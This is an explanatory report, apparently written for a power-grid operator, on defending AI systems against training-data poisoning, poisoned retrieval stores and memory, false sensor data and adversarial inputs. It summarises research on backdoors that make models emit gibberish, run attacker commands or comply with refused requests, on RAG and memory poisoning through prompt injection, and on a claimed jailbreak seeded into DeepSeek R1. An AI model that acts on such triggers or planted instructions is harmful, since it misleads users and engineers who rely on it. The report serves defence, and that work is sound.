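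Poisoned training data can cause errors that standard benchmarks miss. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public text collection that developers use to train language models. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched uncorrupted models on the usual benchmarks. The attack didn't rely on a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt, so a patient could get a false answer to an ordinary question.

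The researchers themselves put the misinformation into the data, which an outsider could not do. But the experiment shows that a good average score is weak evidence of accuracy on any one narrow subject. An engineer who relies on the operator's assistant for switching procedures should want it tested on those procedures.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

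The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

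A poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers. For a text of *n* tokens,

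perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model assigns to token *i*. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Random text scores far higher than sensible text, and the researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents the attack failed.

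The poisoned documents were a tiny part of the models' training data. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

- The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens: 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%.
- The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens: 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, as an earlier experiment assumed, the larger model would have required about 155,000 such documents. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

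The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can vary. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured sensitivity to poison at several points during training and found that it depends on both training progress and model size. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and later training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

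The same pattern held for the smaller sets used in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor made the model comply with dangerous requests that it would otherwise have refused. However, the experiment assumed that the attacker could write directly to the fine-tuning set.

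The evidence for pre-training is narrower. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, such as writing gibberish. A model may need more examples to learn something complicated. Results at 13 billion parameters also do not show what would happen in the much larger commercial models. Souly and colleagues did not put the models poisoned in pre-training through realistic safety training, which could have removed the backdoor.

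### Whether later training removes the poison

Two studies from 2026 have tried to fill that last gap, and at first sight they disagree.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoning was meant to plant a backdoor that would make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. The researchers then gave each model three stages of clean post-training to turn it into an agent that types commands on a computer.

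The attack survived with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. The agent had 32 attempts at each test prompt, and the attack counted as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the attacker had to plant a rare string in something the agent read, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts, even for the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

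Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over its rival. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included comments favouring that company, again at up to 0.1% of the tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, the clean model preferred the company in 52.5% of comparisons and the poisoned model in 71.5%. After clean instruction training, the figures were 51.3% and 54.0%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the poisoning effect after this training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

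Later training removed more of the poison from larger models in one study, while the attack grew stronger with model size in the other. The model sizes overlap only partly, and the measures differ, since a success is much more likely in 32 attempts than in one. The kind of behaviour the poison teaches probably matters most. An opinion about two companies can appear in any conversation about them, and general training in how to answer questions may dilute it. A rule that applies only when a trigger is present never comes up in clean training, so nothing corrects it. If this is right, developers can expect post-training to weaken slanted opinions but should not count on it to remove backdoors.

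The threat also depends on how much poison an attacker can insert. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post roughly 13 million comments to get that many into a training set. With 2,500 documents, which would take about 63,000 comments, the rare-string attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The comparison is rough because a comment is only part of a page, but it suggests that a lone commenter could not come close to the 92.7% result. An insider or an attacker with many websites could come closer.

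### Buying part of a dataset for $60

Comments are a fairly new concern. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed earlier that outsiders could tamper with web datasets. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the pictures again. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains can replace the pictures that later users download, while the captions stay the same. The researchers call this split-view poisoning.

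"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million pictures, for $60 a year. The collections store links to pictures, so an attacker could buy expired domains and serve different pictures from them. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as they intended in 60% of trials. They also bought a few expired domains to count visitors, served no pictures from them, and identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

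Wikipedia had a different weakness. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on twice-monthly copies of the encyclopaedia, and a program saves the articles for each copy in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before the program saves it gets the false version into the copy, where it remains even after the live article is corrected.

Some of this has improved. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six added integrity checks. The researchers also supplied code that lets the most popular download program use those checks. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes for their contents. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection, so protecting Wikipedia protects very little of the collection.

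Carlini and colleagues checked all of one dataset and a sample of another for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack, and found nothing malicious.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim and the activists

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that attackers have since poisoned a major model. In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. They say the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote.

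The claim is plausible, since a small number of documents can be enough to poison a model, but the evidence for it is weak. For the claim to be true, the text must have been in R1's training data and must have caused the behaviour. Outsiders cannot check whether the text was there because DeepSeek has not published the data. People also find phrases that get around the guardrails of models nobody has poisoned, so success with one phrase is weak evidence of poisoning. A chatbot with web search might have found the text while it was answering, which would be an attack on the data it retrieves, not on its training data.

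A fair test would compare Pliny's phrase with invented phrases of the same kind, with web search switched off, then repeat the comparison on a model whose training ended before the text appeared. Until someone publishes such a test, a defence plan should list the case as an attempt whose success is unproven.

Others want to poison training data as a protest. In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign whose anonymous organisers ask website owners to feed AI crawlers faulty material, mainly code with subtle errors. The aim is to make models worse in general.

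Website owners who take part in the campaign have an advantage over someone posting comments, because they do not have to get past a spam filter. However, the 250-document result does not apply to the campaign, because faulty code has no rare trigger and the model is also trained on a great deal of correct code, which has the opposite effect. AI companies can also collect the campaign's material themselves and filter out anything similar. The effect on commercial models is unknown. Smaller developers who crawl the web with few filters have more reason to worry. So do those who work in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues expect an attacker to reach a larger share of the data.

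### Choosing, sealing and tracing the data

The most useful official advice is a joint information sheet that NSA (2025) published in May with two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It covers most of the defences below, which are listed in the order an organisation would apply them.

The first decision is **which sources to use**. NSA recommends authoritative sources wherever possible, and advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data to do without it for now. The operator can follow this advice and lose almost nothing, because its forecasts need only data from its own meters, a weather service and a calendar. A company that trains large language models would lose a great deal, because trusted collections are far too small for its needs. Relying on trusted sources also doesn't protect against attackers who corrupt those sources,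 for example by falsifying readings from the operator's own meters.

**Hashes and signatures** show whether data has changed since somebody approved it. A cryptographic hash is a code computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same code. The publisher of a dataset attaches a hash to every item, and the user's download program discards items that no longer match, which stops the expired-domain attack. A digital signature also proves who approved the data, and the NSA wants everyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision.

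Computing hashes takes little processing, but a strict hash check can discard a lot of useful data, because even a harmless change such as resizing a picture breaks the match. Carlini and colleagues found that 175 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed within months of its release. A strict check would have rejected nearly all of them, more than 40% of the collection, although the researchers saw nothing malicious in their sample.

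Hashes fail if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but nearly all the third-party download programs ignored them. Like the checksum of a model file, a dataset's hashes cannot reveal poison that was there before the data was approved. Web crawls have no approved original to compare with. Signatures fail when an attacker steals a signing key or recruits the person who holds it.

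A **provenance record** shows where each item of data came from and who changed it. The NSA recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not delete them. Every lasting change to an item becomes a new entry. The training program checks the ledger before each run, and if the check fails, engineers stop the run and audit the data.

Provenance records help an operator recover from poisoning, though they do not detect it. If the operator learns that one labelling contractor was dishonest, the records show which photographs to remove and which versions of the camera model to retrain. Without them, the operator might have to discard all 8,000 photographs. The burden is mostly staff time, plus the occasional false alarm that delays a retraining run. A delay is tolerable for the monthly load forecast because the old weights still work.

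Records are hardest to get for purchased models. The NSA suggests that buyers demand a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. This requires only one contract clause and lets the operator hold the supplier to its claim, but the certificate doesn't cover poisoned data that the supplier has missed.

### Filtering the data and limiting what one source can do

**Filtering** removes items that look wrong. In the experiment with comments, filters rejected about 94% of the pages that reached them, but almost by accident, because the developer had built them to find badly written or repetitive pages. Pages with natural comments passed only slightly more often (7.2%) than pages with planted ones (5.5%). An attacker can make up the loss by posting more. Filters also remove legitimate data, and someone has to check what they removed.

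The operator could compare its meter records with an independent measurement, such as the output of the power stations. This costs more than filtering the records for outliers but works better. In the earlier example, an attacker lowered two cold-evening records by 50 and 100 megawatts. If demand at the same temperature normally varies by 80 megawatts from one evening to the next (an illustrative figure), a filter that catches these records will also delete many accurate ones. These would tend to come from unusual evenings, which are the most important for training the model.

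Some poisoning methods published in 2026 survive inspection of the data, because the poisoned documents read like ordinary ones.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two-thirds of planted false claims in place. Rewriting a large collection takes a lot of computing power, so it makes little sense as a defence unless the developer wants the rewritten text anyway.

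**Deduplication** deletes repeated items. Finding exact copies takes little computing. Finding near-copies takes more, because a program has to compare similar texts. Deduplication helps against somebody who floods a dataset with the same paragraph. It made no difference to the planted comments because the program compared whole pages, and the pages around the comments differed. Comparing single paragraphs would catch identical comments, but an attacker can reword each one.

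The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned samples, provided there are few of them. This is sensible for random errors and false labels, but experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest it does not work well against backdoors, where a hundred times more clean data made little difference. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken a backdoor, but that is a different and more expensive measure.

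**Limiting the share of any one source** protects against an attacker who controls that source. Suppose the operator estimates how much demand rises per degree of cold in each of 20 districts, scaled up to the whole region (illustrative figures). The estimate is 50 megawatts in 19 districts and 10 in the other, where an attacker has falsified the meters. The average is 48, which lowers the forecast for *d* = 8 from 3,400 megawatts to 3,384. The median, the middle value when all 20 are in order, is still 50. The attacker would have to falsify readings in about half of the districts to move the median far.

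The drawback is that the model also ignores a district that really has changed, perhaps because many households there have bought heat pumps. Engineers should investigate a district that stands out before excluding it.

A developer could accept at most 100 web documents from any one site. An attacker with 250 documents could easily get around this limit by using three sites, and comments spread over thousands of sites would never reach it. The NSA describes a stricter version for pictures, in which a developer trusts a caption only if the same picture and caption appear on many websites. This makes an attack much harder, but it also removes all true information that only one site has published, such as a manufacturer's notice about a defective insulator.

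### Testing the trained model

Testing is the only one of these defences that a buyer can apply to a finished model without the supplier's help. A trustworthy test set reveals poisoning that lowers general performance, as it does with other sabotage. For the operator's cameras, running the 500 test photographs takes little computing time. Most of the expense is in collecting the photographs and having experienced engineers label them. The operator must keep the set away from anyone who supplies training data.

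Ordinary tests miss backdoors. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Testers can try likely triggers, but the number of tests needed grows quickly when they have no idea what the trigger is.

Hu and colleagues therefore have more confidence in restricting what the agent can do. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before any damage occurs, so an organisation can check commands before they run, allow only those on a list, or ask a person to confirm the risky ones. These checks slow the agent down and annoy its users, who may start to approve everything. They also don't protect against a model that only gives advice, such as the operator's assistant.

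## Protecting the data a system reads while it works

A sound model gives a wrong answer if somebody feeds it false data, as happened when the operator's forecasting model received the false weather feed. Unlike poisoned training data, false live data does harm as soon as it arrives and usually stops when somebody removes it. It reaches AI-driven systems through sensors, through the documents in a retrieval store, and through the notes that some AI agents keep from earlier conversations.

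### False readings that pass the error check

Because meters drift and fail, control rooms use a program called a state estimator instead of acting on raw readings. It combines the readings into a best estimate of the grid's condition and checks whether they are consistent with each other. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), the full version of a 2009 conference paper, shows how an attacker can shift the estimate with false readings that still pass the check.

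In the simplified linear model they used, the readings are

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *x* is the list of quantities the control room wants to know (the state), *z* is the list of readings and *e* is the meters' errors. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, and it follows from the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The estimator chooses the value *x̂* that brings *Hx̂* as close as possible to the readings. The differences that remain, *z* − *Hx̂*, are the residuals. If the square root of the sum of their squares exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

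Suppose two identical lines carry equal power, 10 MW each, into one of the operator's substations. One meter measures a single line and another measures both lines together, so *H* = (1, 2). If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate of the power on each line is (*z*₁ + 2*z*₂) / 5. The alarm threshold is 0.5, and all figures are illustrative.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residuals | Alarm |
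|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 (both true) | 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |
| 11 and 20 (first one false) | 10.2 | 0.8 and −0.4 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 11 and 22 (both false) | 11 | 0 and 0 | 0 | No |

In the last row the attacker has changed both readings in proportion. The same trick works on a grid of any size. If the attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, the estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the residuals are

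*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

exactly as before. The check finds nothing because the false readings are the ones the meters would have produced if the state really had changed by *c*.

With *m* meters and *n* state quantities, an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct such an attack. In the example, *m* − *n* is 1, so the attacker needs both meters. An attacker on a large grid often needs far fewer than that formula gives, because each meter's reading depends on only a few of the state quantities. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually plant a chosen error in one state quantity by falsifying 10 meters.

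The paper acknowledges that the attacker faces real obstacles. *H* changes whenever the operator takes a line out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and experienced staff might notice that something is wrong.

### False readings from a neural network

Newer attacks do not need *H*. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) simulated such attacks in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*. The attacker sits between the substations and the control centre, trains a neural network on old readings and replaces the real readings with the network's output. The usual error check caught at most 5% of these attacks.

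Detectors that use machine learning can do even worse. In a companion paper, *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026), the same researchers trained five detectors on the older *Hc* attacks. Four of them were nearly perfect at recognising those attacks but recognised none of the new ones. On the most affected line of a small test grid, the false readings typically made the estimated flow wrong by 4.9 MW, about 16% of the true flow, compared with a normal error of 0.3 MW.

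However, the false readings are too clean, because a neural network learns the predictable part of the readings and tends to leave out the random noise that real meters produce. The estimator measures this noise by dividing each residual by the meter's usual error and adding up the squares. On the small test grid, the sum was about 41 in normal operation and about 8 under attack. The usual check raises an alarm only above 56.9, so it misses suspiciously low sums. A two-sided test with the same rate of false alarms would raise an alarm below about 25 or above about 61. In the experiments, tests of this kind caught up to 99% of the attacks, and they add almost no computation because the estimator already computes the sum.

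A control room should add the lower limit, but it is unlikely to help much against a careful attacker. Neither paper tested an attacker who puts noise back into the false readings, and the old records used to train the network also show roughly how noisy the meters are. The lower-limit test is much weaker when the errors of different meters rise and fall together. It also doesn't detect the older attack, which leaves the real noise in place.

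### False weather during a blackout

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, traced how false data fed into a learned load forecast affects customers. In their simulation, a blackout splits a local network into four islands, each with its own small generators, and the operator reconnects customers in stages. The plan for each stage relies on a forecast of how much power those customers will draw.

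The forecast uses 72 hours of past demand and weather. The attacker alters only the weather data, which comes from outside suppliers, often over channels without strong authentication. By querying the forecasting service repeatedly, the attacker learns which weather values affect the forecast most. In the worst-hit island, altering four values made the second stage fail and left 81% of demand unmet. Altering six values left 22% unmet in another island, and altering eight left about 1% unmet in a third. The remaining island recovered fully. The choice of values mattered more than their number, since a cruder attack that altered 72 values did no harm in the third island.

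The 81% figure makes these results look more alarming than they are. In the worst-hit island, the plan was based on a load of 2,822 kilowatts and the real load was 2,844, a difference of 0.8%. Ordinary forecasts often miss by more than that, so a plan this tight could fail without an attack. The simulation also stops when a stage breaks a technical limit, whereas control room staff could try to reconnect fewer customers. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more balancing capacity in reserve for the later stages, which protects against ordinary forecast errors as well as small deliberate ones. The operator can also restrict who may query its forecasting model, which makes it harder for an attacker to find out which values to change.

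### Five planted texts among millions

The operator's assistant depends on documents much as the control room depends on meters. When an engineer asks a question, a search program converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this list with those of all the texts in the store, and gives the language model the few texts whose lists are closest. For an attack to succeed, a planted text therefore has to resemble the question closely enough for the search program to select it, and to lead the model to the false answer the attacker wants.

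In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how hard it is to make a system give false answers by planting texts in the store it reads. They chose 100 questions from each of three public collections, picked a false answer to each question, and planted five short texts per question. The attacker could not read the store or query the language model. A system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of the questions when the store held 2.7 million texts, 99% when it held 5.2 million and 91% when it held 8.8 million. With a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rate was still between 94% and 100%.

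A larger store gives no protection because a planted text competes only with other texts on the same subject. The number of texts the model receives matters more. The search normally selected five, and nearly all of them were planted. When it selected more, the extra texts were genuine and the attack succeeded less often.

The defences tested did little to stop the attack. Rewording the question before the search only reduced the attack's success rate in the smallest store from 97% to 87%, so an attacker does not need to guess the exact wording. A language model had written the planted documents in good English, so a filter for badly written text could not catch them without also rejecting many genuine ones. Removing duplicates made no difference.

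### How current models respond

The models in that experiment date from 2023. Attacks now take less effort, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one planted text per question. Newer models vary widely in how often these attacks succeed against them. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates of 47% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% for Llama 4, but it tested only 15 scenarios per model, so the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude is two scenarios. In *DenialRAG* (2026), a planted text that instructed the model what to answer worked on GPT-5.2 in 91 to 99% of cases, while presenting the false claim as an update worked best on GPT-5.5. A buyer who tests an assistant with one kind of planted text therefore learns little about its resistance to other kinds.

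Attack success rates measured in the laboratory may also be too high for a real store. *Confundo* (2026) points out that most stores split long documents into pieces before indexing them, and that earlier attacks work only when this step is skipped, for example because the test documents are very short. Splitting is not a defence, however, because the paper also develops an attack designed to survive it.

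Figures for defences need the same care. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that researchers usually count a refusal to answer as a failed attack, so a defence can look excellent by refusing most questions. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence and found that existing defences stopped some attacks but also introduced new false answers. The operator should ask a vendor how often the attack succeeds, how often the assistant refuses, and how often it answers correctly when nobody is attacking.

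The construction study also mentions an attack well suited to the operator's store, in which someone changes a single value in a genuine document. Checks that reliably block planted instructions have difficulty with such edits. If somebody changes a clearance distance in a manual from 3.1 metres to 2.1 (illustrative figures), the page still has the right author, layout and tone, and every other sentence on it is true.

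### Assistants that search the web, and the Pravda network

If an assistant searches the web, an attacker who cannot write to the operator's store may still reach the assistant by planting a web page. As *FORGE* (2026) notes, that page has to outrank real pages in the search results. This is harder than adding a file to a folder.

Popular discussion sites make it easier to plant poisoned text where AI systems will retrieve it, because their pages already rank well in searches. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. For many common subjects, including financial and medical ones, the reports repeatedly relied on the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. After an entire Reddit forum was poisoned, 30 to 53% of reports cited the poisoned content,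 although it made up only 0.5 to 4% of the text the agents retrieved. The attacker did not need to know the user's question.

For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,933 misleading documents and gave them to three deep research systems, including Google's Gemini Deep Research. The systems adopted false conclusions more readily from some kinds of source and styles of writing than from others. Adding more documents after the first had little further effect. When language models checked the documents separately, they consistently recognised them as misleading, but the systems could still adopt the documents' conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

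The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov, a US news site about government contracting, mentions a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Later research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

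Those citations show that the pages reach chatbots, but not how often chatbots mislead people with them. A chatbot may cite a page in order to reject its claim. It may also cite the network because hardly anyone else has written about an obscure event, which reflects a shortage of reliable pages more than the network's skill. The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. Questions that repeat one of the network's own stories will lead a search straight to its pages, while ordinary questions about well-covered events should do so much less often. A useful measurement would separate these kinds of question and count only answers that present a false claim as true. Without one, a defence plan can treat the attempt as real but should not assume a large effect on ordinary users.

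Political propaganda is less of a threat to the operator than false information about little-covered topics in its own field. Few websites discuss a particular model of circuit breaker, for example, so if someone published a convincing false page about it, a search might return little else.

### Why a planted memory outlasts the conversation

A language model does not retain a conversation once it ends. Some agents therefore save notes in a separate store, and the software adds the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. The model then treats these notes as established background.

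This changes the effect of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Those instructions normally stop having an effect when the conversation ends, but if the agent saves them as a note, they can affect later conversations too. Suppose the operator's assistant had a memory and read a ticket falsely saying that crews no longer need to test a certain substation for voltage before earthing it. The assistant saves this as a fact about the substation. Three weeks later, another engineer asks how to prepare the site, and the answer leaves out the test. The engineer has never seen the ticket, and somebody may have deleted it by then.

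There is little evidence that criminals or states use memory poisoning. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that the technique is mainly demonstrated by security researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely. This is one practitioner's judgement rather than a count of incidents, and real cases would be hard to recognise if weeks passed between the planting and the damage. Kasabji adds that a single session with a new assistant reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of saved notes, so the operator should repeat its tests on an assistant with a full memory.

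### Securing the readings

A meter can attach to each reading a code that it computes from the reading and a secret key. The control centre repeats the computation and rejects readings that somebody has altered on the way. In the two-meter example, authenticating the second meter would be enough, because its reading would stay at 20 and an attack of the form *Hc* would be possible only if *c* were zero. On a real grid, the authenticated meters must determine the whole state by themselves, so the operator needs at least as many of them as there are state quantities. The operator can authenticate those meters first and the others later. Old meters may need replacing, and somebody has to manage the keys.

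Authentication shows which device sent a reading, but not whether the reading is true. A false value from a meter that an attacker has tampered with will still pass authentication. If one contractor maintains all the meters, or they share one key, a single intrusion can compromise them all. Similarly, a secure connection to a weather service doesn't protect against false temperatures sent by an intruder inside the weather company.

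The operator could install thermometers at its substations as an independent check on the weather feed. If the feed gave 11 °C while the thermometers showed 7 °C, the discrepancy would be obvious at once. Changes smaller than the normal difference between the two would go unnoticed, so the operator has to cover these with reserves. As with the operator's two forecasting servers, the comparison fails if one intruder can reach both sources. The attacker in the neural-network studies could have replaced the thermometer readings too if they had travelled by the same route. A phone call to a technician who reads the instrument on site costs very little and is enough for an occasional check.

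### Controlling what the assistant reads and remembers

The operator can decide who may write to the retrieval store. Manuals change rarely, so two named engineers can reasonably approve every new version, and the operator can compare the stored copy's hash with that of the approved one. This would reveal the altered clearance distance. Tickets are harder to control because every crew and contractor writes them. The assistant can keep them in a separate collection and use them to answer questions about what happened, but never about how to carry out a procedure. Waiting for approval causes delay, which is dangerous when a safety notice is urgent.

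These limits fail if the attacker steals an approver's password or breaks into the systems of the supplier that writes the manuals. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario that includes tampering with a documentation channel further up the supply chain, in which case the operator would approve the false page in good faith. An attacker who controls both the supplier's manual and its notices can make them match.

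Source labels let the engineer see where an answer came from. The search program should attach them, with the document's name, version and approver, because a language model that writes its own references can get them wrong. Labels work well when an answer rests on one or two pages, but less well in long reports, where a false claim can gain credit from the correct citations around it. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this citation laundering. If one of a report's 40 citations leads to a poisoned page and the reader checks three at random, the chance of opening that page is 3/40, or 7.5%. Even a reader who opens it will find that it supports the claim, because the attacker wrote it for that purpose.

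For memory, IT Pro reports Kasabji's advice to record where each note came from and when the agent created it, to review doubtful notes and let them expire, and to require a person's approval for irreversible actions. A 30-day expiry would have removed the false note about the substation in time if nobody had asked about the substation sooner. But expiry also removes useful notes, and an attacker who can write more tickets can plant the note again. If the assistant periodically summarises its old notes, the summary gets a new date, so the false claim lasts another 30 days. A note's expiry date should therefore be based on the date of its oldest source.

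### When the sources that agree belong to the attacker

Comparing several sources works well against an attacker who controls one of them, but it can fail when the attacker controls more. Suppose the operator in the two-meter example adds a meter on the other line, which correctly shows 10 MW while the attacker keeps the first two readings at 11 and 22. The estimate becomes 10.83, the residuals are 0.17, 0.33 and −0.83, and their combined size of 0.91 sets off the alarm. A long-established way to clean up bad data is to remove the reading with the largest residual, but here that is the only correct reading. Without it, the estimate returns to 11 and the alarm stops. After an alarm of this kind, somebody should check the meters before any program discards a reading.

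Documents have the same weakness. If an assistant reads five texts and follows the majority, an attacker needs to control three of them. With 20 texts, the attacker needs 11, which is an obstacle for someone who can place only one or two but not for an insider who can add files at will. Reading more texts also makes each answer slower and more expensive. On the web, an attacker can also fake the agreement. The most elaborate pages in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) surround a false claim with made-up ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback that look like independent support.

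The operator should therefore count the people who would have to lie and the systems that would have to be compromised, not the documents. A supplier's manual, a notice that copies from it and a ticket that quotes the notice count as one source. Before carrying out a switching step that the assistant recommends, an engineer should check it against something the same intruder could not have changed, such as a printed copy of the approved procedure or a report from a colleague at the equipment.

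## Protecting model accuracy from crafted inputs and altered weights

A model can give a wrong answer even when it receives true readings and genuine documents. For example, it can report an insulator as sound when the photograph shows a crack that any engineer could see. An attacker can cause such errors by making small changes to the input, which is called evasion, or by changing the model's weights.

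### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula for evasion in a single step:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

Here *x* is the input, for example the brightness of every point in a photograph. The gradient shows, for each of these numbers, whether raising it would increase the model's error and how fast. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the error, whereas the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase it. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change.

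Suppose the operator's camera model were linear and used 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1 (all figures are illustrative). It multiplies each value by a weight of +0.5 or −0.5 and adds up the results, and a positive total means "cracked". A photograph of a cracked insulator scores 3. The attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every value with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the 1,000 changes lower it by 5, to −2. The model now classifies the insulator as sound, although the picture looks the same to a person.

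Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.16, because most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore cope well with poor light and still fail against an attacker. The effect also depends on the number of inputs. The two-weight load forecast has only one input, and a change of 0.01 °C moves the forecast by half a megawatt.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real image models, though not linear, behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly, which makes them vulnerable in the same way as linear models. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

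An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attacker without them can train a similar model, craft inputs that fool it and try them on the real target, which often works. The operator's camera model was fine-tuned from a supplier's pre-trained model that other customers can also get, so keeping its weights secret offers only limited protection.

### A stop sign with stickers

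Outdoors, an attacker cannot alter every pixel of an image. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) instead put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern computed to work from different distances and angles. Their classifier mistook the sign for a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

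The researchers had trained this classifier themselves and knew its weights. Commercial sign-recognition systems are harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial cars. The attacks succeeded every time against one function of one system, but overall they succeeded much less often than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it, so an attack has to work continuously as the car approaches.

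The operator could copy this idea by having its drones photograph each insulator from several positions and sending a repair crew if any picture shows a crack. This would produce more false alarms and more pictures to process.

### Training on attacked pictures

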